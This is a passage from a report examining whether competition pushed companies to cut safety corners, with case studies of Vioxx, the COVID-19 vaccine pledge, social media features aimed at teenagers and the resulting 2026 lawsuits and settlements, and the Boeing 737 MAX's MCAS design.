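The two American estimates come from David Graham, an FDA scientist whose testimony appears in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). He considered 28,000 extremely conservative. That figure would be too low if Celebrex also caused heart attacks, because it comes from comparing Vioxx with Celebrex. His higher range could be too high, because VIGOR used a double dose and naproxen may have protected the heart a little.

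The worldwide figure in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* is much too high, because patients in APPROVe took Vioxx every day for up to three years, while many ordinary users took it for a few weeks.

Estimates of the deaths are even less certain. Graham thought that 30 to 40% of the people in his higher range had died, which would mean about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the American toll at about 100,000 heart attacks but only 10,000 deaths. A reasonable conclusion is that Vioxx caused tens of thousands of heart attacks in the United States, but any more exact figure depends on the assumptions.

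### Celebrex afterwards, and the settlements

In December 2004 researchers stopped giving Celebrex to patients in a cancer-prevention trial because those on 400 or 800 mg a day were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo. The FDA kept Celebrex on the market but required its strongest type of warning, and Pfizer agreed to pay for a large trial of heart safety. Pfizer withdrew Bextra, its other COX-2 drug, in 2005.

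That trial, PRECISION, was published in 2016. It compared Celebrex with naproxen and ibuprofen in 24,081 arthritis patients who had heart disease or a raised risk of it. Merck had declined to run this kind of trial in 2000. Over the trial, 2.3% of patients on Celebrex had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, against 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. Celebrex at moderate doses was therefore about as safe for the heart as the older drugs. This finding is less secure than it appears, because more than two thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug and the average dose of Celebrex was only about 209 mg a day. Even so, if naproxen protected the heart as strongly as Merck's theory required, patients taking it should have had far fewer of these events than the others.

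The first jury to hear a Vioxx case awarded a widow $253 million in 2005, though an appeal court later overturned the verdict. Merck fought the cases one by one and won 12 of the next 17. In November 2007 it offered $4.85 billion, less than two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the rest. About 50,000 claimants would receive an average of some $97,000 each, before lawyers and health insurers took their share. In 2011 Merck paid the US government $950 million over its marketing of the drug. Pfizer settled most of the injury claims over Celebrex and Bextra for $894 million in 2008, and paid $2.3 billion in 2009 over illegal marketing, mainly of Bextra.

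### A rushed launch, an unasked question and a muffled warning

Accounts of Vioxx often run three failures together, and rivalry explains them to different degrees.

There is little evidence that Merck rushed the launch because of Celebrex, and no document shows that it dropped a planned heart trial to catch up. A patent expires on a fixed date, so even if Celebrex had never existed, each month of delay would have cost Merck a month of protected sales, about $200 million at the 2003 rate.

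Merck's failure to study Vioxx's effects on the heart clearly weakened a safeguard, and probably a very important one. A large placebo-controlled trial begun in 1999 might have exposed the danger years earlier. But the emails of 1996 and 1997 are about how Vioxx would look beside aspirin and the cheap older painkillers. Those were competitors too, and Vioxx had to look better than them to justify its price. A company with the only COX-2 drug on the market would have had the same reason to avoid studying the heart risk. Prospect blames investors, who expected each big drug company to keep finding products with sales above $1 billion a year.

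Rivalry with Celebrex had its clearest effect on the warning. Merck wrote the instructions of May 2000 to answer a claim about Celebrex, and it paid its representatives according to market share. This is better evidence for the first of the four questions than anything on the Comet or the DC-10. The decision also weakened a safeguard, because doctors who saw the card received false reassurance. Some of them would probably have switched their patients to another drug, as doctors who had noticed the heart attacks in VIGOR did. (Graham's finding that the 2002 label did nothing to reduce high-dose prescriptions is a reason not to assume that many would have.)

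It is harder to say whether the harm would have happened without Celebrex. Competition made Merck play down the danger more aggressively, but it probably did not create the motive, because Merck would still have had billions of dollars to protect. Without Celebrex, Merck would also have had fewer critics, since Celebrex's salespeople had a strong incentive to tell doctors about the heart attacks, and Celebrex gave doctors a similar drug to prescribe instead. The evidence is also one-sided, because Waxman's committee received no documents from Pfizer and could not judge whether Merck behaved worse than its competitors.

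### The vaccine makers' pledge

In 2020 drug companies were racing again, this time to produce the first COVID-19 vaccine. Russia approved one in August before completing large trials, and President Trump suggested an American vaccine might be ready by the November election. Many people feared that the FDA would come under pressure to approve a vaccine too soon.

On 8 September the chief executives of nine competing companies, including Merck and Pfizer, publicly pledged to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The trial also had to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA. The pledge removed the fear that a competitor would gain by applying on weaker evidence, which is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe.

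The vaccine companies had an unusually strong shared interest in keeping the pledge. A harmful vaccine from one company could have made people refuse the others' vaccines too, whereas a doctor who lost faith in Vioxx was likely to prescribe Celebrex instead. The pledge was also easy to make, because it mostly repeated what regulators already expected and set no penalty for breaking it.

In October the FDA made the standard more precise by asking for safety data covering about two months after the last dose for at least half of the participants. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied on 20 November, once they had those data. Nobody can tell whether any company would have applied earlier without the pledge, since the FDA's requirement alone might have prevented it. The companies kept racing, and Moderna applied ten days after Pfizer.

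## Social media growth and features released before safety review, 2004 to 2026

Unlike the vaccine makers, social networks don't need a regulator's authorisation before they release a product. An engineer at Facebook can change a service that billions of people use without asking anyone outside the company, so a safety review happens only if the company wants one. Social networks also have an unusually strong reason to release features quickly.

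### Why networks race to grow

Each new user makes a network more valuable to the others, which economists call a network effect. A network of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten people can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190. The formula exaggerates the benefit, since nobody wants to hear from everybody, but people join the network their friends already use. A network with a small lead therefore tends to extend it, and a shrinking network becomes less valuable to the people who stay.

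News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011. By then Facebook, which Mark Zuckerberg had started at Harvard in February 2004, had overtaken it, even though MySpace had started earlier. A lead in users is also less secure than the formula suggests, because people can keep accounts on several networks at once.

### "Move fast and break things"

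Facebook's motto until 2014 was "Move fast and break things." Zuckerberg told investors in 2012 that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough." In practice, this meant releasing many small changes instead of a few large ones. Engineers tested their own code rather than handing it to a separate department, and the company updated its website at least once a day. A tool called Gatekeeper let them show a new feature to a small share of users first. They compared those users with everyone else, kept the feature if the numbers improved and switched it off if they got worse.

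The method is good at finding faults that quickly show up in the data. If a new button crashes the page for 1% of users, engineers can see it within minutes and remove the button. The method works badly when the harm is rare, slow or something the company does not measure. If a stalker uses a new feature to find his former wife, the company counts the extra page view as a small success. In 2014 Facebook changed the motto to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", which addressed crashes but not harms such as stalking.

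### Google Buzz, 2010

Google added Buzz, a social network, to its email service Gmail on 9 February 2010. Facebook had about 400 million users at the time, and Google had no social network of similar reach. A social network is of little use to people who have no connections on it, so Google made each Buzz user automatically follow the people they emailed and chatted with most. Many users' lists of contacts appeared on their public profiles unless they found the setting that hid them.

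People email many others who are not their friends, so a public list of frequent contacts could reveal a journalist's source or a therapist's patient. One woman wrote that Buzz had exposed her to her abusive former husband. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later noted that Google had received thousands of complaints, some about contacts who were former spouses, patients, students or competitors.

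Google normally tested new products on a panel of outsiders, but it tested Buzz only on its own staff of about 20,000, as the product's manager told the BBC. Staff were a poor substitute because Google employees emailing one another at work had much less to keep private. Four days after the launch, Google replaced automatic following with suggestions of whom to follow.

The FTC accused Google of deception in March 2011. Google had told Gmail users that it would use their information only to provide email, and it had enrolled some people in parts of Buzz, its social network, after they declined to join. The resulting order required Google to run a privacy programme and accept independent audits for 20 years. Google shut Buzz down the same year.

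Competition with Facebook plausibly explains the dangerous default, since Google was starting six years late and needed users. It explains the lack of outside testing less well, because a delay of a few more weeks would hardly have mattered against a six-year lead, although Google's managers may have thought otherwise.

### Facebook Live, 2016

Twitter released Periscope, an app that let anyone broadcast live video from a phone, in March 2015. Facebook offered its own version to celebrities that August and to users around the world in April 2016. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Zuckerberg had put the engineers on "lockdown", Facebook's term for a period of intense work on a single goal, to finish the feature.

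Facebook was not ready to moderate live video. Its moderators mostly reviewed posts after users reported them, which is too late when violence is being broadcast live. The Journal counted at least 50 violent acts on Facebook Live in roughly its first year, including murders and suicides. In April 2017 a man in Thailand broadcast himself killing his baby daughter, and the video stayed online for about a day. Nine days after the killing, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it already had, which it could have done before launching live video.

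More reviewers did not solve the problem. In March 2019, a gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, streamed 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook Live. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and nobody reported it to Facebook until 12 minutes after it had ended. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the next 24 hours. It could have launched Live with a rule suspending people after a single serious violation, but it introduced that rule only two months after the attack.

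There is fairly good evidence that rivalry drove the launch of Facebook's live video, because Facebook was visibly following Periscope and worked in a hurry. It is harder to say how much harm the launch caused, because most victims of the attacks shown live would probably have been attacked without a camera, though a live audience may have encouraged some attackers. Live video also had public value. In July 2016 Diamond Reynolds used it to show the aftermath of the police shooting of her boyfriend, Philando Castile.

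An internal Facebook memo from June 2016 suggests how some executives thought about growth. Days after Facebook Live had shown the killing of a man in Chicago, Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, wrote that connecting people was justified even if someone died in a terrorist attack planned on Facebook. He also wrote, "The best products don't win. The ones everyone use win," which is a fair description of a network effect. When the memo leaked in 2018, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate and had not agreed with it even at the time. Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it.

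### Snapchat's speed filter, 2013 to 2021

In December 2013 Snapchat, an app for sending photos that disappear, added a filter that showed the user's speed on a photo. Its most obvious use was in a moving car. On 28 May 2017 three young men, aged 17, 17 and 20, were in a car in Wisconsin when one of them opened the filter. The car reached 123 mph, left the road and hit a tree, killing all three.

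Two of the families sued Snap, the company behind the app. They said that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100 mph, and that Snap knew of earlier crashes. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving. A federal appeals court ruled in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) that the suit could go ahead. Section 230, a provision of American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but the court held that it did not protect Snap from a claim about the design of its own product. The court did not decide whether Snap was at fault. Snap removed the filter the following month.

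There is no evidence that Snap skipped a planned safety review to release the filter. Snapchat did have rivals in 2013. Facebook had recently tried to buy it, reportedly for $3 billion, and Facebook's photo app Instagram had added private messages eight days before the filter appeared. But eight days was too short for the filter to have been a response to those messages. Haste is an even weaker explanation for why Snap kept the filter for more than seven years. Snap could easily have removed it at any time, just as Ford could easily have fitted a plastic shield to the Pinto before 1978.

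### Competing for teenagers

TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, absorbed the lip-syncing app Musical.ly in August 2018 and soon became a leading competitor for teenagers' time. Its feed selects videos by strangers according to what each viewer has watched before, so a newcomer does not need any friends there. That undercut the network effect that had protected Instagram. Instagram answered in August 2020 with Reels, its own feed of short videos. (Facebook, the parent company, renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

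Among features aimed at teenagers, Reels shows the clearest link between a rival's move and the lack of a safety review. Arturo Béjar directed engineering at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and advised Instagram on wellbeing from 2019 to 2021. He testified in August 2026 that Meta had released many products for which "safety was not a consideration in how it was initially deployed", and cited Reels as an example, according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. Béjar was a witness for the states suing Meta, and it is unclear which harms a review of Reels would have prevented.

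Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice president who left in 2020, told jurors earlier in 2026 that he had come to believe Zuckerberg cared most about competition, power and growth. Boland had worked on advertising and partnerships, not on the safety of young users, so his testimony is better evidence of the company's general priorities than of its reasons for any one decision.

TikTok cannot have created those priorities, because it did not yet exist outside China in 2016, the date of an email the states produced that described Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". Competition from Snapchat may still have influenced that goal, since Instagram copied its disappearing "Stories" that August. The states also showed an internal study of children aged about 10 to 12, titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones". A state lawyer summarised its finding as "the younger a kid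 is when they start using the app, the better". This would be useful even to a company with no competitors, because users who start young have more years in which to see advertisements.

Lawyers suing the platforms quoted further internal documents in a filing that became public in November 2025. By their account, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, which would make it harder for strangers to contact them. The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Instagram made the change for new users under 16 in 2021 and for all teenagers in 2024.

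Meta also tested hiding the number of "likes" on posts, which some of its staff thought would reduce harmful comparisons. In 2021 it offered this only as an option. In 2020 Zuckerberg rejected a proposal to ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, arguing that users wanted them and nobody had shown that they did harm. He had a point about the lack of evidence, but a company could use the same argument to avoid ever looking for evidence.

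Meta says the plaintiffs quoted selectively. Its lawyers point to the time-management tools it introduced in 2018 and to Teen Accounts, a set of automatic protections it launched in 2024. The states replied that such tools did little. They accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that very few teenagers used, as OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports.

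The documents are stronger evidence that concern for growth outweighed safety than that concern about rivals did. The growth team estimated how many teenagers Instagram would lose, regardless of whether they switched to Snapchat or did something else.

### Three cases in 2026

Courts began to hear these claims in earnest in 2026. Plaintiffs had learned from *Lemmon* that they could get around Section 230 by challenging a platform's features rather than its users' posts.

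| | New Mexico | Los Angeles | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | the state | a young woman | 29 states, with four going first |
| Defendants at trial | Meta | Meta and YouTube | Meta |
| Main claim | Meta hid the risks to children | negligent, addictive design | deception and illegal collection of children's data |
| Result | $375 million from the jury, $567 million more from the judge | $6 million | settlement of up to about $17 billion, no verdict |
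| Latest position | Meta is challenging both awards | both companies have appealed | settlement approved on 26 August |

The New Mexico jury found in March that Meta had concealed the mental health harms its apps caused. In August a judge ruled on the state's further claim that the platforms were a public nuisance, and Meta now owes another $567 million (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). The money is for a programme to address young people's mental health, and the judge also ordered Meta to delete certain accounts and the associated personal data (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). The judge compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution (WPLG, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The comparison fits the invented firm at the start of this report, which had little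 financial reason to prevent damage it did not pay for.

Even after the ruling, the two awards against Meta totaled $942 million, less than six days' profit, based on the 2025 figure of about $60 billion in Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Investors barely reacted. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that in October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. That is about five months' profit, but the case was not about children's mental health.

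The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and had become addicted to both. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, making their shares of the damages $4.2 million and $1.8 million. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes, including her family life, and that nobody can blame a teenager's mental health problems on a single app. YouTube said it was a video streaming service, not a social network.

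The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube followed within days. The sum awarded is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar claims are pending. LegalReader's *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Lawsuit with Kentucky School District* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one school district in May and that about 1,200 districts still had cases outstanding.

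The federal trial in Oakland, California, opened on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first to try their consumer protection claims, while all 29 states accused Meta of breaking the federal law on collecting data from children under 13. The eight jurors had only an advisory role, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was to make the final ruling (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Meta settled eight days after the trial opened, before she ruled.

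### Does social media cause the harm?

Meta's lawyer in Oakland accepted that some users struggle but argued that research shows no clear link between teenagers' use of social media and lower wellbeing. Many researchers would agree with at least part of that.

In *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. The psychologist Candice Odgers disputes Jonathan Haidt's claim, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), that smartphones and social media caused a sharp rise in mental illness among the young. She argues that most studies find small or mixed effects, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media rather than become unhappy because of it.

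Experiments and natural experiments deal better with that objection. *Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), studied Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. After Facebook arrived at a college, students' reported mental health worsened compared with that of students at colleges that did not have it yet, most likely because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. But these were college students using a simple website, so the result does not apply directly to a 13-year-old on Instagram.

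In an internal Meta study in 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say that Meta buried this result, and Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. Meta's objection is reasonable, because participants in such a study know they have stopped using Facebook and may expect to feel better, but a company that took the question seriously could have run a better study.

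The evidence on sleep is stronger. Lauren Hale, a sleep researcher at Stony Brook University, describes an "overwhelming, widespread consensus" that smartphones and social media harm sleep. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hale's team found young people fell asleep over an hour later, and slept more than 20 minutes less, on nights when they used their phones more than usual. The study compared each person with themselves, so differences in phone ownership between good and poor sleepers can't explain the result, but a bad day could still cause both the extra phone use and the lost sleep.

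Some harms matter regardless of social media's effect on average mood. In a 2021 Meta survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram within one week, and 27% said they had witnessed bullying. The answers are self-reported, but Béjar testified that they showed far more harm than the figures Meta gave the public.

The verdicts do not settle the scientific dispute, because the New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had misled people and the Los Angeles jury decided what had probably happened to one woman. Social media could have a small average effect and still severely harm a minority, which is roughly what both sides in Oakland were describing.

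### A settlement that depends on competitors

Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories on 26 August, without admitting wrongdoing. Texas settled separately for $1 billion. The states are to receive about $12 billion over ten years, and up to $5 billion more on certain conditions. The full $17 billion is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), or less than 1% of that revenue a year if spread over ten years.

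Teenagers will be limited to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, and both apps will block most uses between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Like counts will be hidden by default, and teenagers will be barred from using cosmetic surgery filters. Béjar said the deal "addresses but does not solve" the problems. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes other critics, who objected that the deal leaves infinite scroll in place and that the public may never see the audit reports.

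Unusually, some of the settlement's terms depend on what Meta's competitors do. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules through settlement, law or choice, Meta's time limit falls to one hour per app and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If they do not, Meta may drop its time limit and night-time block after five years instead of ten. The extra $5 billion or so also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying a matching sum, according to Meta (2026).

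Meta justifies these terms by saying that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". The claim serves Meta's interests, but Hale and two colleagues found some support for it in a research letter published in November. They applied the settlement's rules to phone-use records from teenagers in a large national study. Meta's apps accounted for only 19.7% of the time spent on the five biggest platforms.

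| Effect of the rules | On Meta's apps only | On all five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Time removed on days of heavy use | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Use blocked after midnight, on nights when it occurred | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

The researchers applied the rules to past behaviour, so they could not observe whether teenagers would switch, but their figures show how little one company can achieve if the others carry on as before. The Daily Journal reports that in August the judge had asked how likely the other companies were to join, since they were not parties to the case. The states answered that they were suing those companies or seeking legislation.

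A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, and it will pay another $183.8 million if enough other states also settle. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, judges TikTok's commitments considerably weaker than Meta's. She also found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. Meta and TikTok are each paying states to spread the standard they prefer, unlike the vaccine makers, who had promised one another to meet the same standard.

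### Rivalry, or a business that sells attention

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube earn most of their money from advertising, so they would earn more from an extra minute of a teenager's attention even if they had no competitors. If a time limit removes 58 minutes of use, Meta loses the advertising revenue from those minutes even if the teenager goes to bed. Competition adds the risk that the teenager opens TikTok instead, gets used to it and brings friends along. A company with no rival would still resist the limit, but less strongly. Chatbots that hold users' attention may raise the same problem.

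The settlement is a rare hint of how much that extra risk matters. Meta was willing to accept a stricter limit and pay billions more if its competitors had to do the same. The think tank AEI points out that matching rules would reduce the disadvantage of being the only major platform with restrictions. One would expect this if rivalry gave companies more to lose from adopting safety measures.

Other explanations are less flattering to Meta. Equal limits would hurt its competitors more, because teenagers spend most of their social media time on those platforms, and Fortune (2026) described the deal as an attempt to constrain TikTok and YouTube. The promise also commits Meta to little if the condition is unlikely to be met. And Meta accepted a two-hour limit on its own once a trial was under way in which the states put its realistic exposure at around $200 billion. Competition had evidently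 not made such a limit impossible, even though Meta had gone without one for years.

The evidence from the teenage market is mixed on the four questions. TikTok's rise changed what Instagram built, and Béjar's testimony suggests that Instagram released Reels without a safety review. But the decisions the plaintiffs have documented best, such as leaving teenagers' accounts public, protected growth in general. Weak regulation also helps explain these decisions, since no American agency had to approve a default setting before millions of children used it.

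Removing competition might not have prevented much of the harm. Facebook seems to have affected students' mental health in 2004 to 2006, long before TikTok existed, and a network effect can keep people on a platform they would like to leave. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 to leave while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. A monopoly could keep those students just as effectively, and they would have even less power to make it change because they would have no alternative.

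## The Boeing 737 MAX as an answer to the A320neo, 2010 to 2017

The Boeing 737 MAX, unlike a new Instagram feature, needed approval from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, which granted it in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing 346 people. The role of competition in the decision to build the MAX is much better documented than its role in the Comet or the DC-10.

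The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The harsh conclusions are the staff's, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

### From doubt to launch in eight months

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing's competing aircraft was the 737 NG (Next Generation), which Boeing had been considering replacing with an entirely new design since 2005.

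On 14 January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees, "I don't think we will re-engine the 737." He expected Airbus to find re-engining the A320 harder than it thought, and he said customers could not see why a re-engined aircraft made sense. He thought the right answer was probably a new small airliner towards the end of the decade.

That spring Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, called Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. According to The New York Times, the committee's source for this account, Arpey said that American was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus, and that Boeing would have to offer something similar soon to keep American's business.

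On 20 July, American announced an order for 260 jets from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing jets were to be re-engined 737s, which Boeing had never offered and its board had not yet approved (Dunlop, 2011, *American orders 460 jets, including re-engined Boeing 737*). By then the A320neo had nearly 1,200 orders and commitments. Boeing formally launched the re-engined 737 on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 of them.

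The industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that developing a new aircraft would cost Boeing about $10 billion and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion. The new aircraft would also have come later. It had been due in 2019, but Australian Aviation's *Boeing to re-engine 737, pushes new narrowbody back* (2011) reported that analysts by then expected it around 2025.

Albaugh gave a different reason in July. He said the technology for a new aircraft was ready, but Boeing did not know how to quickly and efficiently start building 40, 50 or 60 a month. He may well have been right, though slow production matters most when a rival can deliver in the meantime. Albaugh had also preferred the new aircraft only six months earlier, before American turned to Airbus.

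Shareholder pressure may have made the $3 billion option attractive to Boeing, but the threat of losing American explains why it committed itself in the summer of 2011. Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, the maker of the DC-10, in 1997, and many current and former employees told the committee that finance had gradually displaced engineering since then. The economist William Lazonick found that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, over four times the estimated cost of a new airliner. But shareholder pressure does not explain the 2011 commitment, because continuing to sell the old 737 would have been cheaper still.

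The answer to the first of the four questions is therefore yes. The second is harder to answer because putting new engines on an old aircraft is not dangerous in itself. Airbus was doing the same, and Boeing had already done it with two earlier generations of the 737.

### Larger engines under a low wing

Boeing designed the 737 in the 1960s to sit close to the ground, so that passengers could board by stairs and ground crews could lift luggage into the hold by hand. The engines of the 737 NG cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. Boeing had already flattened the bottom of the engine casings to make them fit. The MAX's engines were larger still, so Boeing lengthened the nose landing gear by about eight inches and mounted the engines higher and further forward on the wing.

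The new position changed how the aircraft flew when its nose was high. The angle between the wing and the oncoming air is called the angle of attack. If it is too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, the wing loses lift, and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding engine thrust at a high angle of attack pushed the nose up further, towards a stall.

Test pilots noticed a related problem in a steep, tightening turn that the FAA requires for certification. As they pulled back on the control column, the resistance decreased, but the rules required a smooth response. A pilot who feels less resistance can easily pull too far. Boeing first tried to correct the airflow with small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

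Boeing then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It read the angle of attack from a sensor on the side of the fuselage. If the angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

### How MCAS gained authority

The original version of MCAS activated only at high speed, when the aircraft had a high angle of attack and was under an unusually strong force, as in a tight turn. Airline passengers would almost never experience these conditions. The system could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees.

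In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly when close to stalling at low speed. On 30 March Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before.

Boeing had already used a more cautious version of MCAS on a military aircraft, the KC-46 refuelling tanker.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
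|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors feeding MCAS | at least two | one at a time |
| Movements of the stabilizer | one per activation, with limited power | repeated, up to 2.5 degrees each |
| How pilots could disable it | pull back on the control column | follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting its electric power |

The MAX also had two sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight and did not compare it with the other. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down. These sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment, and CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

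Boeing relied on a single sensor because it rated a false activation of MCAS as less than "catastrophic", the grade engineers give to a failure likely to destroy the aircraft and kill several people. FAA guidance holds that no single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure, but the lower rating did not require a second sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already knew how to handle, and would respond within about four seconds.

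Boeing had evidence against this assumption from the start. In simulator tests in 2012, one Boeing pilot reacted in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer who reported the tests asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, since some pilots might not recognise the fault quickly enough. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having sent them to the FAA. The wording of these documents hardly changed after the redesign, even though MCAS could now move the stabilizer much further.

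In December 2015 another engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against him, a different engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Those at a review meeting on 22 June decided that a false sensor reading did not justify a redesign, because other systems would also react to one.

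Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, told the committee's staff in 2020 that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

The tanker makes it hard to excuse the single sensor as ignorance of a new technology. Rivalry with Airbus explains why the MAX needed MCAS far better than it explains why MCAS had only one sensor. The engineers did not mention Airbus in their exchanges. They had convinced themselves that pilots would cope, much as de Havilland's chief structural engineer had dismissed the flaw in his cabin test. However, the minutes of the June meeting record that the agreed changes needed no further flight tests, which may be a sign of schedule pressure.

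### The promise of no simulator training

The FAA sorts pilot training for a new version of an aircraft into five levels, A to E. At Level A, a pilot may only have to read a bulletin. Level B adds lectures or a computer course, with a test. Level E requires time in a full flight simulator or in the aircraft. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than Level B training to fly the MAX, with no simulator time.

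This was valuable to airlines because simulator sessions cost money and take pilots off flights. There were also few simulators for the new aircraft. In February 2015 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned colleagues that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers. Easy training presumably also helped Boeing against Airbus, since an airline replacing its 737s with A320neos would have had to retrain its pilots much more thoroughly.

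Boeing backed the promise with a $1 million rebate in its contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer to fly the MAX. Boeing would owe the rebate on each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the rebate would have cost it about 7 or 8% of its profit on Southwest's aircraft. Losing a selling point with every other 737 airline would probably have cost Boeing more.

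The promise influenced the design. In May 2013 Teal sent senior engineers a list of 14 unresolved issues, one of which was how to keep training to 16 hours or less at Level B. He listed threats to that goal, including an autopilot change that adding MCAS had made necessary.

Boeing also left a backup system called synthetic airspeed off the MAX. Airliners measure their speed with probes that sense air pressure, and a blocked or damaged probe can give a false reading. Synthetic airspeed is calculated independently from other instruments, so the crew can tell when a probe is wrong. A Boeing engineer objected to leaving it off. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did so partly because of the system's cost and partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training, which Boeing wanted to avoid.

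The synthetic airspeed case is better evidence on the second of the four questions than MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, because a commercial promise counted directly against a safeguard. But synthetic airspeed may not have saved anyone. MCAS responded to the angle of attack rather than to airspeed alone, so synthetic airspeed would have stopped a false activation only if Boeing had also used it to check the angle-of-attack sensor.

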